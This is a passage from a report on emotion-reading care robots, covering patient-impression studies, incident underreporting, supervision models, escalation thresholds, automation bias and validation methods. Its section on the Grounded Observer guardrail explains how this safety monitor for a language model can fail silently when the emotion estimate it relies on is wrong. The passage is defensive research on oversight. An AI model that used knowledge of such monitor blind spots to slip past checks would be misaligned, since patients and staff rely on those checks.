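A robot's choice of words can also influence how staff see a patient, even if all its facts are right. Chita-Tegmark (2019), in *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes*, tested this by having 188 people recruited online read a conversation in which a health care provider asks a robot how a patient's treatment is going. In one version the robot talks about the patient's needs and choices, and in the other about how faithfully the patient has followed the plan. The patient departs from the medication schedule and skips the exercises equally often in both.

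The participants then rated the patient on qualities such as honesty, competence, self-discipline and hostility, from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning a better impression. The average was 1.93 after the patient-centred report and 1.53 after the task-centred one (p < 0.001). Although participants thought less of the patient after the task-centred report, their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the versions.

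Chita-Tegmark repeated the experiment with 254 new participants and stories about weight loss, dance lessons and firefighter training. The effect appeared again overall but was not significant for weight loss alone. The participants were laypeople who knew only what the robot had said about the patient. A nurse who has met the patient may be harder to influence, while a doctor who reads the record before a first meeting is closer to the participants' position.

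Older research she cites suggests that such impressions can affect care. Doctors were almost three times as likely to recommend intensive care for a hypothetical patient described as upbeat and courageous as for one described as sad and discouraged, though they had ranked emotional state as important only 6% of the time. In another study, people who were not specifically medical professionals offered the least help to patients who showed little emotion. A robot that describes a patient with Parkinson's disease as "flat" or "unresponsive" could therefore lead people to give him less attention, even if they believe they ignore such remarks.

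The patient is the person most likely to know that the robot's description of her is wrong, but she usually does not see it, and the doctor who reads it has no video to check it against. Staff may copy the error from one handover to the next for weeks, and if they reduce her treatment because of it, the description can begin to appear correct. Correcting the record helps later readers, but it does not make up for missed physiotherapy, and staff who have already formed an opinion of her may keep it.

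### When a robot contradicts a person

In most of these cases somebody could object to the robot's version, but they might not. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a Furhat robot, acting as a family's healthcare assistant, tells a user at 4 pm that it is time for their medication. The user remembers the time as 5 pm. The participants imagined being the user and decided what to do.

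Of the 176 respondents, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. One would have taken no medication, and nine gave another answer. The researchers also asked for the most likely reason for the disagreement. The table gives the four most common types of answer.

| Most likely reason | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
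| A clock change | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| A fault or wrong information in the robot | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

The researchers interpret the results as a tendency to trust the robot too much. The overall majority is weak evidence for this, because the video never shows which time was right, and a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory. The 16 people who blamed the robot but still obeyed it are better evidence, although some may have thought taking a pill an hour early was harmless.

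A detailed explanation from the robot changed whom people blamed. When the robot gave no explanation, 50% thought the user had made a mistake. When it gave details from its records, 22% thought so, and 35% suspected someone else had changed the information. This may simply be because the detailed version mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account. In the group given no explanation, 61 of 88 people followed the robot, compared with 52 of 88 in the group given one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A friendlier manner made no significant difference either.

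The participants judged a fictional person's memory from a video, and the robot's only possible error was about a time. A patient may be harder to persuade that she is comfortable, because she has much better evidence about her own pain than about a schedule. The nurse outside the room doesn't have that evidence. To her, the robot's report that the patient is "calm" resembles the 4 pm reminder, since both are plausible statements from a machine that keeps records.

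People with relevant knowledge can be better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested a chatbot's text advice, without a robot, on community health workers known as ASHAs. When the chatbot was introduced as coming from the health department, the workers followed only 9.1% of its wrong answers to clear-cut questions and trusted 90.5% of its correct ones. When it was presented as a friend, they rejected 25% of its correct advice. The workers could check the advice against their own knowledge of the subject, but a nurse can check a robot's report only if she has seen the patient.

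### What the incident record contains

As of early December 2026, no known harm to a patient has been traced to a social robot's reading of emotion or intent. This finding is based on news coverage, incident databases and published trials. The raw event reports held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could include a case that nobody has written about.

Two hospital cases come up in discussions of robots that upset patients, and neither involved a misreading. In one, a hospital in the Chinese province of Jiangsu withdrew a lifelike robot in November 2026. The robot, meant to answer patients' enquiries, had a woman's face, long dark hair and a white medical uniform. On standby, it stood facing an escalator with its head lowered, so people coming up suddenly saw what looked like a motionless woman. According to *“把人吓飞”的仿真机器人进医院，合适吗* (席, 2026), a commentary for China Youth Daily, someone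 complained on 25 November and the hospital removed the robot the next day. *医院机器人“吓飞”患者，智慧医疗别只顾着炫科技* (新京报, 2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, mentions complaints from several patients. Both commentaries rely on another outlet's reporting. The problem was the robot's appearance and position, and neither account suggests that it had tried to read anyone's feelings. Patients and visitors could see what was wrong, which helps to explain why the hospital acted so quickly.

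The other case happened in Fremont, California, in March 2019. A robot with a video screen rolled into the intensive care room of Ernest Quintana, who was 78 and had chronic lung disease, and a doctor on the screen told him he would probably die within days. Quintana died two days after arriving at the hospital. A human doctor made and delivered the prognosis, so the case involved no machine inference. Inquirer's *California Man Learns He's Dying from Doctor on Robot Video* (2019) reports that Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear and that the machine could not reach the other side of the bed. His granddaughter had to repeat the news to him.

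The hospital said that doctors had visited the patient before the call and that the call was not used to give the initial diagnosis. It regretted falling short of the patient's expectations, and said its policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room during remote consultations. The case is evidence about how staff should deliver a prognosis and why it is useful to have someone at the bedside who can notice when the patient has not heard.

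Databases of AI incidents contain related events, but their headlines need checking. The OECD's monitor lists the Cambridge toy study under the title *AI-Powered Toys Cause Emotional Harm to Young Children Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). According to the explanation below the headline, the article reported no actual injury, so the OECD classes the event as a hazard, not an incident. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) does record an injury, after a humanoid robot collided with an elderly spectator at a public demonstration in Chengdu. Bystanders could see this failure of movement and connect it with the robot immediately.

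### Why the absence of reports says little

Surgical robots have a larger incident record than social robots. An analysis in the AI Incident Database counted 10,624 reports to the FDA about robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. The reports do not prove that the robots caused these outcomes, but somebody had a duty to report and a visible event to describe.

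A social robot's misreading of a patient may go unreported. US makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. This duty may apply to the robotic seal PARO, which has US approval as a medical device according to AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, but it does not apply to companion robots that are not legally medical devices. Even when a medical device wrongly reads a patient as calm, the error may not look like a malfunction, since the camera, software and screen all worked as designed.

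*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 FDA reports about devices that use AI. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, most of which concerned a machine that identifies microbes or an app-based blood glucose monitor. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report. The three event types are malfunction, injury and death, and none of them fits a model that performs poorly for one group of patients. Two reports were filed as deaths, but the device was not thought to have caused either death. The FDA planned to move device reports into a new public system by the end of May 2026, which should make them easier to search but will not fill in missing details.

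According to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, official records leave out more than 95% of the adverse events documented in patients' medical records. If hospitals reported 5% of the harms caused by robots' misreadings, each independently of the others, the chance that the official record contained none of 20 such harms would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The real chance could be higher, because staff would first have to realise that the robot's reading was involved, and they usually record a late diagnosis of infection simply as a late diagnosis.

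Near misses would give earlier warning because, according to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, many of them usually precede a serious event and have the same causes. For robots, a near miss might be a nurse finding a patient in pain despite a "calm" reading and treating her in time. The nurse has little reason to report it, as nothing bad happened. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a set of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and only 4% a near miss. If near misses are more common than harm, most of them go unreported.

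However, counting reports will not show how often a robot misreads patients. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, notes that the number of patients and the reporting culture both distort such counts. A ward with ten reported misreadings may simply have more patients or more careful nurses than a ward with none. To calculate a rate, a hospital would also need to know how many readings the robot made and how many of them someone checked.

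Trials could record what follows a misreading, but they seldom do. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults*, reviewed 11 studies, including some with Pepper and PARO, and could rarely separate safety problems caused by the device from general medical complications. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* reported no adverse events caused by the robot, but its safety questions covered collisions, falls and feeling unsafe, so a misreading that delayed care would not have been recorded.

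Studies of clinical AI without a robot have a similar gap. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Better reporting is possible even where the treatment is behavioural and the patients are frail. In *REPORTING OF ADVERSE EVENTS IN BEHAVIORAL INTERVENTION TRIALS*, Scerpella and colleagues (2019) listed 126 adverse events among 250 pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and their caregiver, and judged that the programme had caused none of them.

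Small trials would miss uncommon harms even with perfect reporting. If 25 patients use a robot and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 11%, because at that rate all 25 would be unharmed about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). Most of the humanoid studies that Cui and colleagues collected had 25 or fewer participants.

Investigators also need to reconstruct what happened. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues consider robot accidents inevitable and use a case study to work out how to investigate them. TUM's *More transparency in the human robot interaction* describes a data recorder, developed by researchers in Munich and Graz, that captures events while a nursing-care robot is in use. To help explain a misreading, a recording would have to include the original signal, the robot's interpretation, its reply and what the staff did next. If the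 hospital keeps only the interpretation, such as "calm", investigators cannot tell whether the patient looked calm or the software misread her.

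## How people supervise the robot, and whether supervision works

To prevent harm when a robot misreads a patient, a hospital needs someone who can notice the mistake in time and who has the power to intervene. A recording helps investigators only after the harm is done. The usual ways of supervising a robot differ in how far they meet these two requirements.

### Who sees what, and when

| Arrangement | What the supervisor sees | When | What the supervisor can do |
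|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote operation | Live video and sound from the robot | Throughout | Choose everything the robot says and does |
| Approval of each action | The proposed action, and usually the patient | Before each action | Accept, refuse or replace it |
| Escalation on uncertainty | Only the cases the robot refers | When the robot calls | Take over that case |
| Later review | A summary, score or log | Hours or days afterwards | Correct the record and change later care |

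In full remote operation, a person interprets the patient's emotions and intentions, so the software cannot misread them. The operator can still make mistakes, particularly when working from another city without ever having met the patient. Each robot also needs its own operator for as long as it is talking, so remote operation moves work away from the ward but does not eliminate it.

An operator has to watch the patient, who may object. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff worried about the person's dignity and thought the robot should stop filming as soon as the person asked. Caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job, even if this somewhat compromised the person's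 dignity. The findings led to software that analyses joint movements instead of storing the camera's footage. This protects privacy, but a supervisor who receives only joint positions cannot check whether the patient's face showed pain.

Later review takes the least time but gives the reviewer the least information. A doctor who reads the robot's entry "calm, reports feeling fine" may notice that it contradicts the nursing notes, but she can't tell from it that the patient was holding still because moving hurt. By the time she reads it, it is also too late to treat the patient's pain that night.

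Escalation lets one nurse cover many patients, since she handles only the cases that the robot refers to her as uncertain. But the robot selects those cases. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong reading, such as that a patient in pain is comfortable, it doesn't refer the case and nobody checks on the patient.

### Approval of each action in autism therapy

The best-developed example of approval comes from DREAM, a European research project on robot-assisted therapy for young children with autism. The children practised imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (looking at the same thing as another person) with the robot NAO. Earlier robots for autism therapy had mostly relied on a hidden operator. The DREAM team wanted to reduce the operator's work without letting the robot act unchecked.

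The child sat at a table fitted with three cameras and two depth sensors. Software estimated where the child was looking, how they were moving and which of six emotions their face showed. It estimated the probability of each behaviour that therapists had labelled in earlier recordings, then used the history of the session to estimate the child's engagement and performance. From these estimates it chose the next step in a script written by therapists. If the child was losing interest, it paused the script and looked for a way to re-engage them. The therapist saw the proposed action on a screen before the robot acted, and could reject it and choose another.

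The therapist's check mattered because the readings were often wrong. Under realistic conditions, the software classified facial expressions correctly 63.7% of the time, and children tended to show several emotions at once. In interviews, four therapists who had worked with the system for about six months welcomed the automatic detection of behaviour but wanted it to be more accurate.

Daniel David and colleagues published the project's two randomised trials in December 2025 in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. The first involved 69 children with an average age of 4.4, and the second 63 children with an average age of 5.9, according to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026). In the first trial, 12 clinic sessions with the robot produced results equivalent to those of conventional therapy. In the second,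 five sessions with a simpler set-up suited to schools and homes also produced equivalent results.

Children in the first trial were more engaged when the robot took part. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, which are weaker evidence of how the children felt than of how they behaved. The researchers also cautioned that no group went without therapy. Some of the improvement in both groups could therefore have come from the children growing older or practising the tasks.

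Scimex's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* notes that a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy. The trials compared conventional therapy with a therapist and robot working together, so they cannot show how the robot would have done alone or how much of the result depended on the therapist's corrections.

The therapist in DREAM also had only one child to watch. If a ward robot proposed an action every 15 seconds and a nurse needed five seconds to judge each one, one robot would take up a third of her time and three would take all of it. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers, a nurse could not approve every sentence that robots say to 30 patients.

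To reduce this burden, the DREAM team designed a way for the robot to learn from the therapist's corrections and make better proposals. This should save work, but it may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. A therapist who rejects one proposal in five has a reason to read each one carefully, but if only one in 200 is wrong, she will usually have approved many good ones in a row before she reaches it.

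Another way to save time is to have the supervisor approve only part of what the robot does. In *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism* (2024), a language model writes what a NAO robot could say, while a human expert chooses the robot's role and decides which texts are appropriate. The researchers tried this in ten-minute sessions with experts and an actor, and asked the experts about their workload and whether the content was suitable. The test did not show whether experts would catch an unsuitable sentence while looking after a distressed child.

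Any system that asks staff to approve a robot's actions also needs a rule for what the robot does when nobody responds. If it falls back on default behaviours, as the paediatric prototype by Lindsay and colleagues does, a nurse who is too busy to respond in effect approves actions she has never seen.

### When the robot should call a nurse

On a ward, then, the robot will have to act alone most of the time and call a nurse when needed. A simple rule for when to call compares the consequences of calling with those of staying silent. Let p be the probability that the patient needs help, M the harm if the robot misses that need, and R the burden of a needless call.

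If the robot stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. If it calls, the expected cost is (1 − p) × R, because the call is needless only when the patient does not need help. The robot should call when silence costs more:

p × M > (1 − p) × R

Adding p × R to both sides gives p × (M + R) > R, and therefore:

p > R / (R + M)

If a missed need is 50 times as bad as a needless call, M is 50, R is 1 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Other needs have different thresholds. The values of M below are again only illustrative.

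| Missed need | M, if R = 1 | Call when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a blanket | 5 | 17% |
| Is in pain | 50 | 2% |
| Has a dangerous infection | 500 | 0.2% |

A robot should call someone even when it estimates only a small chance that a patient is in pain. If it is 97% sure that she is comfortable, there is still a 3% chance that she is not, so it should call. "Call when unsure" is a poor rule if "unsure" means that no single reading is clearly the most likely, because the robot would not call in this case.

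The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the robot assigns a 1% chance of pain to a group of patients, 5% of whom are in pain. It stays silent, with an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per patient, when calling would have reduced the loss to 0.95. Errors of a few percentage points are hard to detect. If the true rate were 3%, a hospital that examined 100 of these patients would still have a 19% chance of finding no more than one in pain, which would look consistent with the robot's 1% estimate.

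The rule also assumes that a nurse always responds in time. Let q be the probability that she does, and suppose that a needless call interrupts her whether or not she responds. A needed call then prevents only q × M of harm on average, and the threshold becomes R / (R + q × M). The threshold rises from 2% to about 4% if she responds to half of the calls, and to about 17% if she responds to a tenth of them. The robot should therefore call less often on a ward where nurses rarely respond, but calling less often does not make the patients there safer.

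Finally, the rule counts a need as missed whenever the robot doesn't report it, but a nurse may find the problem on her next round, which makes M smaller. The robot's value depends on the needs it detects that staff would otherwise have found too late.

### What the calls cost

Suppose the robot system reads 30 patients every ten minutes during a 12-hour shift. That is six readings an hour for each patient:

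30 × 6 × 12 = 2,160 readings

If the detector wrongly reports a need in 2% of readings from patients who are fine, staff get about 43 needless calls per shift, or one every 17 minutes. This 2% is unrelated to the 2% threshold above. It means a specificity of 98%, which is better than that of most detectors described so far.

At four minutes each, the calls would take almost three hours. They may still be worthwhile under the rule's scoring, which gives the 43 needless calls a total penalty of 43 and a single missed need a penalty of 50. The robot would therefore be worth using if it caught one need per shift that staff would otherwise have missed.

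But this calculation assumes that the fortieth call does no more harm than the first. An early call may interrupt a nurse's paperwork, while a later one may take her away from a patient who is about to fall. If the average harm from a needless call rose to 5 units, the calls would do 215 units of harm, and the robot would have to catch at least five such needs per shift. The threshold for calling would rise to 9%.

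Designers can reduce the number of calls by requiring two positive readings in a row. If false readings were independent of each other, this would cut the 43 needless calls to about one. But many errors would recur, as they do in repeated screening, so the actual reduction would be smaller. Requiring a second reading would also delay every real call by at least ten minutes and cause the robot to miss more needs. If it detects a need in 80% of readings, it would detect it twice in a row only about 64% of the time, again assuming independence.

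The robot could also match its response to the risk. It could add a possible need for a blanket to the list for the next round, ask the patient about possible pain if she is able to answer, and call a nurse immediately about signs of a dangerous infection. This would reserve the most urgent calls for cases where M is large.

### What patients, relatives and staff want

*User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* is a Dutch study of what people would expect from a robot that recognises emotions and decides for itself how to respond. Its 57 participants were 32 care professionals, 14 family caregivers, seven people with intellectual disabilities and four people with dementia. People in every group thought the robot might misinterpret a situation and make it worse. Every group also mentioned that professionals would have to check what the robot did,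 because people did not trust the technology enough.

*User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* reports that all groups named the robot's presence when professionals are absent as an expected advantage. That same absence makes the robot hard to supervise, because if no professional is available to comfort a resident at 3 am, none can check how the robot does it. The robot can either wait for approval and lose much of its purpose, or act first and have somebody check the action in the morning.

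The researchers noticed that staff expected the robot to reduce their workload but also asked for remote lockouts, content restrictions and an emergency stop, all of which give them more to manage. The researchers recommend adjustable levels of autonomy, so that a robot gets more freedom as it builds a record of good performance. They also recommend that the robot refer cases to clinicians when its confidence is low and log what it detected and did.

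Professionals in dementia care said that an emergency stop could confuse residents if it shut the robot down without warning, and suggested that the robot first announce that it was going to sleep. They also worried that an agitated resident might press the robot's buttons, and wanted to be able to disable the buttons remotely.

Staff were happy for the robot to turn speech into notes but considered interpretation their own responsibility. This useful distinction would allow a robot to record "said she was fine, eyes half closed" but not "calm", which is an interpretation.

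The robot in this study did not exist yet, so the participants judged a description. The four people with dementia were all living independently when the study began, and nobody with severe dementia took part. The study is good evidence about what people fear and want, but it cannot show how often a robot would misinterpret a situation or whether verification would help.

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked a larger group about existing robots. They showed videos of four types to 298 people with experience in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped patients walk. None was described as reading emotions, but the robot that measures vital signs is the closest comparison because it also observes patients for staff.

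Participants rated all four favourably. On a seven-point scale of ethical acceptability, the vital-signs robot scored 5.85 in the United States and 6.07 in Mexico and Chile, while the robot that helps patients walk scored 6.16 and 6.45. The difference is small but statistically significant. In their written answers, participants worried that staff would rely on the vital-signs robot too much, overlook important signs and gradually lose the skill of taking measurements by hand. If they are right, supervision could get worse the longer a ward uses a robot, because staff would become less able to notice its mistakes.

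Participants in both groups were also sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients may not understand what the robot is. One participant said the robot that helps patients into bed "still has to be watched", and expected to lose time watching it. Londoño and colleagues add that the extra work of learning to operate the robots and fitting them into everyday care could offset part of the benefit for staff. The participants formed their opinions from short videos, not from working with the robots.

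### Software that watches the conversation

If people don't have time to approve each of the robot's sentences, a second program could check the one that generates them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes such a program, called the Grounded Observer. The idea comes from the control of robots' movements, where engineers rarely trust a learned controller completely and so add a safety layer that can block dangerous movements.

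The Grounded Observer mainly targets conversations that go wrong gradually. A robot may give ten replies that are each acceptable and still end up lecturing a person who wanted company. The program works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a reply.
2. Small programs score the reply and the conversation so far, for example for frustration, empathy or length.
3. A set of rules compares these scores with limits. Each rule has a tolerance, which is small for serious matters and larger for questions of style.
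4. If the reply is within the limits, the robot says it. Otherwise the model gets feedback and tries again, or the robot uses a safe reply prepared in advance.

In the ideal version, the program would allow only actions from this set:

A_safe(s) = { a : f(s, a, ξ) is in S_safe for every ξ }

Here, s is the current state of the conversation, a is a possible action, and ξ is everything the robot cannot control, such as the person's reaction. The function f gives the next state, and S_safe is the set of acceptable states. An action is allowed only if the conversation stays acceptable however the person reacts. Nobody can calculate this for a real conversation, so the program uses its scores as an approximation.

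For example, one rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 whenever the person seems frustrated, with a tolerance of 0.05. Suppose the software estimates frustration at 0.82 and the proposed reply scores 0.21 for empathy. The program rejects the reply because it falls short by 0.29. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by only 0.03, so it passes, but the program would reject it if the tolerance were 0.01.

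The rule depends on the estimate of frustration, however. If the software classifies a frustrated patient as calm, the rule never applies and the observer doesn't block a cold reply. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement "may fail silently" when the system cannot detect what a person feels. The observer can stop a bad response when the estimate is correct, but it has little protection against a wrong estimate because it relies on the same one as the rest of the robot.

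Researchers have used the program in homes and schools. In the homes, a robot called Jibo helped adults with autism practise small talk. A camera counted the people in the room, and a microphone helped tell a real conversation from a television. If several people seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. The researchers concluded that the most important safety measure was often for the robot to do nothing. A hospital robot could use the same check to avoid asking a patient about her pain while her family is visiting.

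In the schools, a robot worked in a room where staff take children who are too upset to stay in class. It offered small talk, breathing exercises, drawing and storytelling. Each activity had its own observer, and another observer above them decided when to start, switch or stop, relying largely on signs such as long silences, repeated refusals and fixation on one topic. The robot does not have to name an emotion to use these signs, so they are easier to check than a label such as "angry". If a child kept refusing, the robot stopped prompting, unlike the hospital staff in the NIHR summary who repeated their instructions.

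Ramnauth reports in *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy* that the home training lasted a week and the deployment in New York public schools lasted a month. The 2026 paper leaves the outcome figures to earlier publications and presents the deployments as demonstrations, not as proof that the observer works better than other methods. The deployments show that such a program can run outside the laboratory for weeks, but they are not evidence that it would detect when a robot misreads a patient.

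In the paper's comparison for small talk, a language model instructed only to chat casually kept drifting towards giving information and help, while the observer kept the conversation more stable. The check can cause a delay, because the model may have to write several replies. During small talk, people sometimes took the delay for a thoughtful pause, but an upset child may take it as a sign that the robot doesn't care.

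Ramnauth and colleagues suggest two extensions that would matter in a hospital. The observer could simulate how a conversation might continue before it approves a reply. This might catch a comforting reply that would keep a patient from ringing the bell. Several observers could also judge each reply separately, and the robot could defer to a person when the observers disagree. This would help only if the observers make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same mistaken reading of the patient's face, they will probably agree on the wrong judgment.

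### Whether a person catches the mistake

All of this leaves the final check to a member of staff. That check may not be enough, partly because of automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them question it. They may act on a wrong output, such as a false report of distress, or fail to act because the machine has reported nothing. With a robot that reads patients, failing to act is probably the greater danger, because a nurse who trusts a report that a patient is calm has no reason to check on them.

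A human check can miss many errors. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, clinicians let 58% of the harmful recommendations into their final notes, even though they were treating the patients themselves and so had more information than a doctor who reads a robot's summary the next morning. By contrast, the community health workers rejected most of a chatbot's wrong answers to clear-cut questions when they thought the chatbot came from the health department. Neither study involved a robot or a judgement about a patient's feelings, where the right answer is seldom clear-cut.

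A human check adds more when the person judges independently of the robot. Suppose 100 patients are in pain and the robot misses 20 of them. A nurse who examines all 20 without knowing the robot's reading might miss a fifth of them, leaving four in pain. If she accepts the robot's reading for half of them without examining them, she misses those ten and two of the other ten, leaving 12 in pain. If she always accepts it, all 20 stay in pain.

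Even four may be too optimistic, because the same features can mislead both the robot and the nurse. For example, both see the same still face in a patient with Parkinson's disease. The nurse has an advantage only if she uses evidence the robot lacks, such as by asking the patient to move a leg.

The opposite problem is alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding after many false alarms. Suppose the robot makes four correct calls and 43 needless ones during the shift. A nurse could understandably lose interest, since ignoring every call would be right 91% of the time, but she would miss all four patients who needed her. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. This suggests the worry is realistic, although the evidence comes from clinical software, not robots.

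On a single shift, a nurse could trust the robot too much when it is silent and too little when it calls her. Making the robot more sensitive would reduce the harm from trusting its silence but would cause more false alarms, and making it less sensitive would do the reverse. No threshold setting solves both problems, so part of the remedy has to come from how staff work.

One remedy is for the nurse to assess the patient and write down her judgement before she opens the robot's reading. If the two disagree, somebody checks the patient again. This keeps her judgement independent, but at two minutes per patient, a round of 30 would take an hour. A ward could reserve this procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving a sedative or reducing rehabilitation, and for a random sample of patients whom the robot reads as calm.

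The random sample matters because escalation never alerts staff when the robot confidently misses a problem. If 5% of "calm" readings were wrong, a nurse who checked ten of them per shift would find at least one error in about 40% of shifts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The ward would learn within a week or two that "calm" readings are sometimes wrong.

The robot could also display its uncertainty. A nurse who sees "calm 60%, pain 25%, delirium 10%" has more reason to visit than one who sees only "calm". But the numbers help only if they are calibrated, and Wang found that some models' stated confidence was less reliable for older faces. It may be better to show the evidence for the reading, for example that the face was visible for three seconds and the patient said one word. More detail does not guarantee a better decision. In the experiment with the disputed medication time, a detailed explanation changed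 whom people blamed for the disagreement but made no clear difference to whether they followed the robot.

Both remedies take staff time, which a legal duty to supervise the robot does not provide. In the example, needless calls would take up about a quarter of one nurse's shift, not counting the time spent checking "calm" readings or helping patients who really were in pain. If the hospital cannot spare that time, it could use the robot only for the patients whom a miss would harm most. With six patients instead of 30, the same system would produce about nine needless calls per shift, which would take a nurse about 35 minutes.

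## How such a system can be validated before and during use

A hospital can only decide how much supervision a robot needs if it knows how often the robot misreads patients, and which ones. Finding this out takes five steps, and each depends on the one before.

| Question | Study that can answer it | How far social robots have got in reading emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sensor work? | Recordings on a real ward, including the failed ones | Some studies report usable video frames |
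| Does the reading match a defensible ground truth? | Comparison with an answer obtained without seeing the reading | Tested mostly on healthy volunteers |
| Does it hold in the intended patients? | The same comparison in the patients the robot will serve, including those who are hard to read | Not shown |
| Does acting on it improve care? | A randomised trial with and without the readings | Not shown |
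| Does it still hold after an update? | Old and new software on the same recordings, then on new patients | Not shown |

Validation of intent inference is slightly further along, because the ARI robot team in Paris counted misunderstandings among geriatric patients, although it excluded people with severe cognitive impairment.

### Whether the sensor works

The review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* reports that most research on reading health from faces used pictures or video taken under controlled conditions, and that lighting, background and camera quality may cause problems in practice. *Remembering past emotions* also lists glasses and wrinkles as possible problems. A robot on a geriatric ward at night would encounter all of these.

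A sensor test should count the patients for whom the software produces no reading. Suppose 100 patients are in pain, and the software detects the faces of 70 and flags 56 of those 70 as in pain. Its developers could report a sensitivity of 80%, but a nurse who relied on the robot would be alerted to only 56 of the 100. Leaving out the 30 patients whose faces weren't detected is especially misleading if pain makes a face harder to detect, as it did when Taati's group ran FaceReader on generated faces.

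### What to compare the reading with

For the second step, researchers can ask the patient, have a clinician rate her, or have observers label a recording. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* describes self-report as the gold standard for pain when the patient can give it, although memory and culture influence it and patients may overreport or underreport their pain. It also cites evidence that health professionals may systematically underestimate pain. If they do, software evaluated against nurses' ratings would score highest by underestimating pain too.

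Observers who see only a recording have the least information. Their labels show whether the software's readings match an onlooker's, which in the Monash study was not the same as matching what people said they felt. No examination can establish what a patient feels, so the patient's own account is usually the best ground truth available. A person should collect that account soon after the robot's reading, because patients may forget what they felt or be polite if the robot asks.

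In advanced dementia, how often pain is found can depend greatly on how it is assessed. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, compared methods for 156 residents of seven nursing homes in Maryland. Staff had mostly asked residents to recall their pain over the past five days, and 13% of those they asked had pain by this measure. Researchers also watched all the residents during an activity such as bathing or walking and found signs of pain in 27%, using a scale called PAINAD that scores breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and response to comforting. A robot that agreed perfectly with the staff's assessments would miss roughly half of the pain the researchers found.

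Neither figure is necessarily the true rate. The questions covered five days, while the observation covered one activity. The study had also selected residents whose records showed pain or treatment for it. But residents with better cognition were more likely to report pain, which suggests that the questions partly measured the ability to answer them. Staff had used observation for only 14 of the 66 residents with the most severe impairment, although the assessment guidelines called for it.

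A study of patients who cannot report reliably should use several substitute measures. Researchers could first ask the patient whether she is in pain now, because a person with poor memory may still know that her hip hurts. Two observers who have not seen the robot's reading could score her pain at rest and during movement, and a relative could say whether her behaviour is unusual. A doctor could look for a cause, such as a fracture or a full bladder, and the researchers could record whether treatment changed anything. Any of these measures can mislead, so the study should report how well the robot agrees with each one. A single accuracy figure for the robot means very little if the measures disagree with each other.

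Researchers could also test the software first on similar patients who can still report their pain. If it fails with them, there is little reason to trust it with anyone else. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, since severe dementia may change how a person shows pain.

### When robots rate their own conversations

Asking patients how a conversation went takes time, so it would be convenient if the robot could judge this itself. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts of 25 older adults talking in Swedish with a Furhat robot. Five language models took the robot's role and rated each person's satisfaction, interest, comfort and enjoyment. The researchers compared these ratings with the participants' own.

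Depending on the model, the correlation was between 0.46 and 0.72 for enjoyment and between −0.44 and −0.67 for comfort. The people the models rated as most comfortable tended to be those who had found the conversation strangest. Seven participants had found it both very strange and very enjoyable, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. They had often talked with curiosity about the novelty of speaking to a robot, which apparently led to those ratings.

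Each model gave much the same ratings when the researchers repeated the test, so checking only for consistency would have made the comfort scores look trustworthy.

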